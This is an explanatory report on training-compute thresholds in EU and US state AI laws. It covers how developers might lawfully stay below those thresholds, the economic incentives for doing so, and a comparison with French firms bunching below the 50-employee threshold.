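# Training-compute thresholds in AI law and how developers can stay below them

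## Training compute and the laws that use it as a dividing line

A training-compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a law covers an AI model. The developer counts the arithmetic operations used to train the model. If the total exceeds the threshold, the developer takes on duties such as testing for dangerous abilities, publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the European Union and 10^26 in California. New York and Illinois will also use 10^26 from January 1, 2027.

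A legal threshold based on training compute gives developers some reason to stay below it. They can lawfully try to do so by training a smaller model, adding training to an existing model, training on another model's outputs, or shifting computation from training to when people use the model. Avoidance here means lawfully arranging development so that a model is not covered. It does not include misreporting the total or staying below the threshold for an unrelated reason, such as a small budget. How much avoidance matters depends on what the threshold measures and what happens to developers who cross it.

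### Counting the arithmetic

Training an AI model consists mostly of adding and multiplying floating-point numbers, the format computers use to store numbers with a fractional part. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training totals have more than twenty digits, so people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. The American compute threshold is ten times the European one, a difference of one order of magnitude.

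FLOP here means a total number of operations, not a speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is measured in operations per second, and the total depends on that speed, the number of chips and how long they run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one A100 completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, so reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of them.

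For language models there is a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the chips. A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training it reads text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm repeatedly nudges the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. The total is then roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

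The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds another 4.

Under the rule, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 3.6 times the European threshold and a little over a third of the American one, so the EU's rules for the largest models would apply to it and California's would not. The same model would have passed 10^25 after about 4.2 trillion tokens and would need about 42 trillion to reach 10^26. Performing 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 190,000 A100s at full speed, and more in practice,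 because real training runs never sustain that speed.

The rule is an approximation that leaves out some smaller terms. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token (a common design called a mixture of experts), the calculation should count only the active parameters. The rule also covers a single training run, while every existing threshold law also counts at least some later training.

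As Heim and Koessler acknowledged, there was no standard way to measure total training compute in 2024. They thought this mattered little because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year and would soon outweigh any difference in accounting. This seems right for a model far above the threshold, but it is less convincing for a developer aiming at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, because there a 15 percent difference in what gets counted decides whether the model is covered.

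### Why lawmakers settled on compute

The main reason is an empirical regularity called a scaling law. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. Researchers trained many models of different sizes and found that loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, and predictably enough that they can use small runs to forecast the loss of large ones. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by a roughly constant fraction (about a tenth in an influential 2020 OpenAI study), so steady progress takes exponentially more compute. This pattern applies when parameters and data are sensibly balanced, because a huge model trained on little text wastes much of its compute.

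Legislators care about what a model can do, such as help a novice build a weapon, rather than about its loss, and capabilities improve less smoothly with compute than loss does. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on a test of basic arithmetic, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that performance began to rise sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying ability improves gradually. Either way, more compute has produced more capable models often enough to give lawmakers a rough guide.

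Compute also has practical advantages as a threshold. It is a single number that a developer can easily calculate in advance from the design of the model and the quantity of data. A large run costs millions of dollars and ties up tens of thousands of chips, so companies plan it closely, and a law can attach duties before training has finished or even begun. Outsiders can check the figure to some extent, because a cloud company can see how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design or its data. Runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler put the cost of the chips at about $7 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, on what they call an optimistic assumption about rental prices. A threshold at that level does not affect university groups or most start-ups.

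Heim and Koessler also argue that compute is hard to game. For a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who uses less compute gets a less capable model, which is presumably also less dangerous. By contrast, a developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making it much less capable. This is a good argument against the crudest form of avoidance, stopping training early, but it assumes that the architecture and algorithm stay fixed. It doesn't apply to a developer who changes the method or draws on the abilities of an existing model. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability, but they class this as natural progress, not circumvention.

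*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms for language models are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace held for three years, the gain would be a factor of 16, and a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to a higher level of capability over time, even if no developer tries to evade it.

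For these reasons Heim and Koessler defend the threshold only as a first filter, not as a measure of risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose, so they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They think a developer whose model crosses the threshold should notify the regulator and examine the model closely, and that the findings should determine which safeguards it needs. The cruder a metric is, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties it triggers should be. They point to other fields that work this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks to society.

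Critics of thresholds have mostly disputed the assumed links between training compute, capability and risk. Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk is too unstable to build rules on. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) called the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", since so much ability now comes from how people run a model after training. Ansari still considers the threshold useful as a pre-screen, so defenders and at least some critics agree on that use.

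Defenders of using a compute threshold as a filter tend to say little about how unequal its two kinds of error are. If a harmless model falls above the threshold, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork, and the results can show that nothing more is needed. A dangerous model below the threshold may never be tested, so the mistake may go unnoticed. Developers who deliberately keep their models below the threshold make this second kind of error more common.

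### Seven measures

Seven measures have set or proposed a training-compute threshold. Four are now law, but two of those have not yet taken effect.

| Measure | Line (FLOP) | Status, December 2026 | Further condition | Main duties above the line | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | None | Report training plans, security of the model and test results to the government | None of its own |
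| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Vetoed September 2024 | Training compute worth over $100 million | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, incident reports | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 | None, but the developer can contest the presumption | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, cybersecurity | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
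| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Issued January 2025, rescinded May 2025 | Unpublished models only | Licence to export the model | Ordinary export-control penalties |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | In force from January 1, 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus a filed disclosure statement; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
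| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | In force from January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The American measures that lapsed or failed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, contained the first compute threshold to take legal effect anywhere. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the federal government. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are all a thief would need to run it) and share the results of red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The order set no fine of its own and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that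 lets the government demand information from industry. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but every later American measure in the table reuses the 10^26 threshold.

In February 2024 the Californian state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's optimistic price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the dollar condition would have determined which models were covered. The two thresholds coincide at around $2.60 an hour. Chips also deliver twice as much arithmetic per dollar roughly every two years, so a fixed dollar threshold corresponds to more FLOP over time, while a fixed FLOP threshold covers increasingly cheaper runs.

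SB 1047 was also the most demanding of the American measures. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down fully, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million run.

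Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting in part to its size test. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Newsom then set up an expert working group, whose June 2025 report led to SB 53. Analysts at the California Assembly described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

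The AI Diffusion Framework was an export control that the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and a group of close allies. It did not cover models whose weights were already public. The department announced on May 13, 2025 that it was rescinding the framework, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it.

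### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold and the largest fines. Every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, has basic duties, such as those on technical documentation and copyright. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Above 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the machines it runs on.

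When a provider notifies the Commission, it can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on grounds such as its measured abilities or number of users. Keeping a model's total to 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore makes coverage in Europe less likely but does not rule it out, whereas a total of 9 × 10^25 FLOP would rule it out in California, where the threshold is 10^26.

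The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its rules took effect in stages. The duties on model providers began on August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, on August 2, 2026, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the main rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that it did not change the August 2026 date for models.

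The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrective measures and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On August 24, about three weeks after these powers began, the Commission's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reads the requests as a sign of active enforcement.

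Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, far more than any of the American state laws allow.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share most of their wording. All three define a covered model, which they call a "frontier model", as one that learned from broad data, produces general output, can adapt to many tasks and took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. Including integer operations stops a developer from avoiding the count by switching number formats. A highly specialised model falls outside the definition at any size.

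California's law came first. Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it has applied since January 1, 2026. Anyone who has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier developer, even before the run reaches that number. The law has no equivalent of the European presumption, so it covers a model above the threshold even if the developer can show it is harmless, and doesn't cover one below it, however capable.

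A second threshold, based on revenue, divides these developers into two groups. When they release a covered model, developers in both groups must publish a basic transparency report that includes the model's release date, languages and intended uses. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against employees who raise concerns.

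The law places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, secures the model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. It must also include summaries of its risk assessments in its transparency reports and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

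The fine is at most $1 million per violation, and the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations owes the state a transparency report and incident reports, but the clause sets no fine for failing to deliver them. New York and Illinois limit their main penalties in the same way. The compute threshold therefore has financial consequences mostly for companies already above the revenue threshold, and their behaviour would show whether the laws lead developers to stay below the compute threshold. The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, which gives a fast-growing company some delay. Training through a subsidiary would not help, because the revenue of affiliates counts too.

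When a model stays below the compute threshold, the state mostly loses information. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose what they do and find. Developers don't have to disclose any of this for a model trained with less than 10^26 operations, though the law encourages them to report incidents involving these smaller models.

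The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers who had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models, and to models that passed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and replaced the cost test with the $500 million revenue test. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Descriptions of the law from 2025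 are therefore out of date about who is covered.

New York's amended law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), still differs from California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, naming their main owners and a point of contact. They must renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day. The law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

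Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. It keeps the 72-hour deadline, the two levels of fine and the disclosure statement, which must be renewed yearly here. Unlike the other two laws, it also requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it is complying with the act's safety requirements. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Illinois is the first state to require such audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out, though California's vetoed 2024 bill would have done so too. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but developers don't have to publish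 a framework or submit to audits, the costliest requirement, until a year later.

Illinois and New York will each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed statements. California keeps no such list. Each company there determines for itself whether it has passed the 10^26 threshold, and outsiders mostly have to infer this from whether the company publishes the required documents.

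The definitions in all three states are nearly identical, so a developer in effect faces one American threshold at 10^26. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed this as the basis for a de facto national standard and calls the approach "reverse federalism". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists Michigan and Massachusetts among the other states that have considered similar bills.

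The federal government could still override the state laws that use this dividing line. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that promised a national AI standard to override state rules, and the White House set out its framework in March 2026. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) notes that two earlier attempts to override the states through legislation had failed. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it.

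## When it pays to stop just below the line

While these laws stand, a developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP can accept the duties that come with a covered model in the American states, or shrink the run to 0.99 × 10^26 and avoid nearly all of them. Economists call a threshold like this a notch, meaning a point at which crossing by any amount brings a fixed extra cost, in this case that of the whole compliance programme. Income tax brackets work differently, because the higher rate applies only to income above the line. If many developers respond by shrinking their runs, the result is bunching, an excess of models just below the threshold and a shortage just above it.

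### The developer's choice

Let V(C) be the value to the developer of a model trained with compute C, counting all the revenue and other benefits it expects from the model. Let p be the price of one unit of compute, so that the run costs pC. With no law, the developer would choose the run C* that makes V(C) − pC as large as possible. Now add a threshold T and a fixed compliance cost K, which is the same for a run 1 percent above T as for one ten times larger. A developer whose C* is above T earns more by stopping at T if

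V(T) − pT > V(C*) − pC* − K

The left side is the profit from the largest run that stays outside the law, and the right side is the profit from the preferred run after paying for compliance. Rearranging gives

K > [V(C*) − V(T)] − p(C* − T)

The bracket is the value the developer loses by training a weaker model, and the last term is the money it saves on compute. Stopping at T pays if compliance would cost more than the lost value minus the savings.

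When C* is only slightly above T, a developer loses very little by stopping just below T. At C*, the last unit of compute is worth just what it costs, since otherwise the developer would have bought more or less. Giving up a few units therefore saves almost as much money as it loses in value. The net loss grows roughly with the square of the distance between C* and T, and once it exceeds K, stopping no longer pays. Only developers whose C* lies between T and that point will stop below T. Quadrupling K roughly doubles the width of this range.

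To estimate the band, suppose every doubling of compute adds the same amount to V. The net loss from stopping at T is then pT × (r ln r − r + 1), where r is C*/T and ln is the natural logarithm. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, pT is about $7 million at the European threshold and $70 million at the American one. The table shows the largest preferred run that a developer would cut back to the threshold.

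| Compliance cost K | Threshold 10^25 | Threshold 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| $5 million | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| $10 million | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |

The band is proportionally wider in Europe because a run at 10^25 is cheap, so the same compliance cost is large beside it.

These figures probably overstate how many developers would shrink their runs to stay below the threshold, because they assume that a developer can buy all the compute it wants at price p. If a developer is short of chips, its last unit of compute is worth more than its price. If that unit is worth twice its price, cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^26 to 10^26 costs about $17 million on the same assumptions, compared with $1.3 million for a developer with no shortage. Competition can also make cutting a run more expensive, if customers switch in large numbers to whichever model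 is slightly better.

Developers would also pass through the band quickly as their training runs grow. At the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler reported for the largest runs, a developer's planned runs would grow from 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^26 in about three months. Many developers would never plan a run inside the band, because one model would fall below it and the next well above it.

### What a smaller run gives up

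V(T) depends on how much worse the smaller model is. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, use a scaling law from Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind described in 2022. In the form they use, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Dividing compute by some factor therefore multiplies loss by that factor to the power 0.15:

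- Cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^26 to 0.99 × 10^26 divides compute by 1.21 and raises loss by about 3 percent.
- Halving the run raises loss by about 11 percent.
- A tenfold cut, from the American threshold to the European one, raises loss by about 41 percent.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that loss varies randomly by about 1 percent, so they treat 2 percent as the smallest change that researchers can reliably detect. By their formula, lowering the loss by 2 percent takes 14.4 percent more compute. A developer could therefore cut a training run from 1.14 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26, and researchers couldn't reliably tell from the loss that the model was worse.

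The formula has several limits. In the Chinchilla law, the exponent applies only to loss above a floor, which reflects the unpredictability of text and can't be removed by training, so total loss rises by smaller percentages than those above. The 2020 OpenAI study found that ten times the compute cuts loss by about a tenth. This implies an exponent near 0.05, at which halving a run's compute raises loss by only 3.5 percent. Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so applying the law at 10^26 FLOP extrapolates well beyond the runs it was based on. The law also assumes a good balance between model size and data, and it covers only the first, largest stage of training.

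A 3 percent rise in loss does not translate into a known drop in a specific ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Another way to judge a cut in compute is by how long it sets a developer back. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, the cut from 1.2 × 10^26 to 0.99 × 10^26 operations sets a developer back about two and a half months, and a halving sets it back nine. A tenfold cut sets it back two and a half years, which hardly any developer competing at the frontier could accept.

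### Compliance cost against training cost

Published figures for K are scarce. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to how providers can meet the AI Act's duties, says little about cost except that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* quotes that line and reports a 2024 estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that complying with the rules for a high-risk system would cost roughly $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards. That comes to $1 million over four years, but those rules cover uses such as hiring, not frontier models.

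A frontier developer probably pays more. It has to test for dangerous capabilities and protect the model weights from theft. Under the code it must also report some incidents within two days, so it needs people ready to investigate them. Some companies would do much of this anyway, and only the cost of the extra work counts towards K. That cost may still be considerable in Europe, since CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. A range of $1 million to $10 million for a first covered model seems plausible, but the true figure could lie outside it.

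A fine adds its expected value to K, so a 5 percent chance of a €15 million fine adds €750,000. A developer willing to break the law would weigh the expected fines against the cost of complying. In California, where the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, breaking the law could be cheaper if the developer ignored the damage to its reputation.

Estimates of training costs also vary. Pistillo and Villalobos put a run of 10^26 FLOP at around $100 million, while Heim and Koessler put it at $70 million. The gap is wider at 10^25 FLOP, where the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives tens of millions of euros and Heim and Koessler give $7 million. Heim and Koessler's estimates leave out staff and experiments. All of these figures date from 2024. If chips kept getting cheaper at the usual pace, Heim and Koessler's $70 million run would cost a little over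 $30 million by the end of 2026.

On these numbers, a K of $5 million is between 5 and 16 percent of the compute bill at the American threshold. At the European threshold, it could approach or exceed the compute bill, depending on which estimate is right. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue would spend 1 percent of that on K. The company should cross the threshold and comply if the weaker model would lose it more than $5 million after subtracting the savings on compute.

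### Which developers face the notch

In the three American states, K depends on revenue as well as compute. Below $500 million in revenue it is close to zero, so a start-up has almost no reason to shrink a run. Companies that face the full K are the ones that can most easily afford it. Among them, AI specialists mostly want runs far above 10^26, outside the band. The company most likely to shrink a run to stay below the threshold is a large one in another business, such as a bank or a retailer, that wants one model of about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP as a side project.

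The revenue test creates a second notch at $500 million. A company already training covered models has some reason to keep its revenue below that figure for another year, though turning away customers to save a few million dollars would rarely make sense.

Much of K is also a one-time cost. Once a company has written a safety framework, hired testers and set up incident reporting for one covered model, complying for a second costs much less. Keeping the second model at 0.99 × 10^26 saves only the tests and documents specific to that model. The notch is therefore much smaller than in the table for a developer that already has a covered model on the market.

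Europe has no revenue condition, so small developers face the full notch there. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold reduces what developers gain by staying under it. If a developer puts the probability of designation at q, stopping at T saves only (1 − q)K on average. Since q is higher for a very capable model just under 10^25 than for a mediocre one, this power most discourages avoidance for very capable models, where avoidance would matter most.

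The threshold may also change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update the 2023 figure, but that it has not committed to doing so. A developer slightly above 10^25 might hope for a higher threshold, which would free it from the duties without any change to its model.

Being covered can also bring benefits. A hospital or bank choosing a model may want evidence that someone has tested it for serious risks, and a published framework and incident procedure provide some. CSET says that companies that sign the EU code gain legal certainty and trust, and have less administrative work than providers that prove compliance in other ways. CSET is comparing covered providers with each other, so most of these gains lower K rather than reward a company for crossing the threshold.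 Trust can be a reward for crossing, because an uncovered competitor may lack it. If the trust that comes with coverage is worth B, the net cost of coverage is K − B, and a developer has no reason to avoid the threshold when B exceeds K. However, a developer can get some of B without crossing by publishing a framework voluntarily.

### Whether avoidance defeats itself

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game, which implies that avoiding a threshold is partly self-defeating, because a developer who cuts compute also cuts the model's capability and hence its risk. Wachter (2024), in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, argues instead that the European threshold gives providers a reason to optimise models to fall under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". This is a prediction, and she doesn't name a provider that has done so.

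According to the loss calculations, a tenfold cut in training compute would make a model far weaker, as Heim and Koessler say. A 17 percent cut would make it only slightly weaker and would remove all the duties that depend on the threshold. Because capability falls gradually with compute but the duties end all at once, the notch model predicts that nearly all developers who cut compute to avoid the duties will make small cuts.

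In Heim and Koessler's favour, a model whose training is cut to 0.99 × 10^26 operations is no more dangerous than other models trained in the same way with that much compute, which lawmakers had already decided to leave out. If lawmakers put the threshold in the right place, a few more models just below it do little harm. This defence fails if the developer makes up for the smaller run with better data or with methods that the law doesn't count, which is what worries Wachter.

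Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, thinks such substitutes are already strong. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. She attributes such results to better data and optimisation, among other things. If compute matters this little, V(T) is close to V(C*), so the developer loses little by stopping at the threshold and the regulator gains little safety.

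Comparing parameters exaggerates the difference between the models, though. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, the small model took 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon took 4 × 10^24, so Falcon used about five times as much compute, although it has about 22 times as many parameters. The smaller model also came out later, so part of its advantage is general progress. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) points out that the leading language models at any given time have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Small models tend to catch up with old large ones, but the newest large ones stay ahead. Stopping at the threshold is therefore a serious disadvantage for a developer that competes at the frontier, but a minor one for other developers.

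Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warns that developers might game thresholds "rather than meaningfully address risks". The paper relies heavily on Hooker's essay, so it adds a developer's endorsement more than new evidence.

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024) that developers already want to spend less on compute, and that a threshold gives them one more reason to use less of it. American banking law also regulates banks more strictly once they reach a certain size, but Ball notes that companies generally want to grow in spite of such rules. He cites a Cohere model, released a year after the original GPT-4, that outperformed it with roughly an eighteenth of the parameters.

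Ball is right that the incentive exists, but it applies in fewer cases than this suggests. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 operations gains nothing under these laws by reducing it to 4 × 10^26, so the threshold adds no incentive beyond the price of compute. Developers may also use greater efficiency to build a better model instead of a cheaper one. Under the assumption behind the table, a developer that learns to get twice as much from each operation still buys the same number of operations. Greater efficiency therefore doesn't move its runs below the threshold, though it makes any model already below more capable.

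### Misreporting and training across several sites

A developer that trains with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and declares 0.99 × 10^26 is misreporting. It keeps the full value of the larger run but risks punishment, whereas a developer that stays below the threshold gives up some value and breaks no law. Misreporting and avoidance can be hard to tell apart in practice because the counting rules leave room for judgement, and two honest accountants could put the same run on different sides of the threshold. Hooker argues that an underspecified FLOP measure leaves loopholes that are easy to exploit, and cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

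Training one model in several data centres at once doesn't reduce its training compute, though some writers have suggested that developers could escape a threshold this way. If four sites each perform 3 × 10^25 operations on the same model, its training compute is 1.2 × 10^26. But if a different cloud company runs each site, each company sees only a quarter of the run, and a false declaration is harder to catch unless the companies compare records.

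Ball describes this problem in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required data centres to identify customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. Ball notes that a customer could have split a run into as few as three or four parts and stayed below that level at each facility. Splitting a run is difficult because the sites must keep exchanging updates to the model's weights, and the speed of light limits how fast they can do it. It also has ordinary uses, such as spreading a large run's electricity demand across several places, so training across sites is not itself a sign of concealment.

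Ball isn't very worried that OpenAI or another leading company would hide a run this way, and is more concerned about other actors. Transformer's article goes further, arguing that a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie to the government about it with a good chance of being caught. The comparison with K supports this for large companies. A lie would save a few million dollars at most, many employees would know the true size of the run, and California's law protects those who raise concerns. The argument is weaker where nobody checks the figures and there is no penalty for false ones.

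### French firms at the 50-employee threshold

French employment law is a closer parallel than bank regulation because employees, like compute, are a cost that companies would reduce if they could. A firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2012, revised 2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used French tax records from 1995 to 2007 to study how firms respond to these rules, with a focus on about 200,000 manufacturers.

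The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in these records it spiked at 49 employees and dropped sharply at 50. Garicano and colleagues fitted a model in which better managers run larger firms and each firm chooses between staying at 49 and paying the extra costs, much like the developer's choice above. They estimated that firms that would otherwise have had 50 to 58 employees stayed at 49. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12 percent had the same number a year later, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47.

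They estimated that the rules add 2.3 percent to the cost of labour above the threshold, partly offset by a small fixed saving. Hiring the fiftieth worker raised a firm's yearly costs by about a fifth of one average wage, or roughly €6,700. That is 0.4 percent of the wage bill for 50 people, yet on these estimates it was enough to hold back firms that would have been up to 18 percent larger. This matches the notch model's prediction that even a modest K can produce a noticeable band, because small cuts cost so little.

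Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, found that much of the spike came from under-reporting instead. Employers write the headcount on the tax return. When Askenazy and colleagues recalculated the same headcount from social security records, which employers can't easily manipulate, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring fewer workers than they had rose from about 50 percent just below the threshold to about 70 percent at it. Firms with 51 employees were especially likely to leave out two and firms with 52 to leave out three, which put both at 49 and is hard to explain as careless counting.

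Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it could explain their results. They argued that workers are hard to hide and that France had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. They also found that investment per worker rose just below the threshold, as if firms were buying machines instead of hiring. But understated headcounts would produce part of this pattern too, because dividing a firm's true investment by too few workers inflates the result. Askenazy and colleagues have better evidence on the spike itself, since they measured the same quantity from a more reliable source. Garicano and colleagues' estimate of the cost of the rules is less vulnerable to misreporting, because it rests mainly on a shortage of firms at all sizes above the threshold, and they obtained similar results from payroll data.

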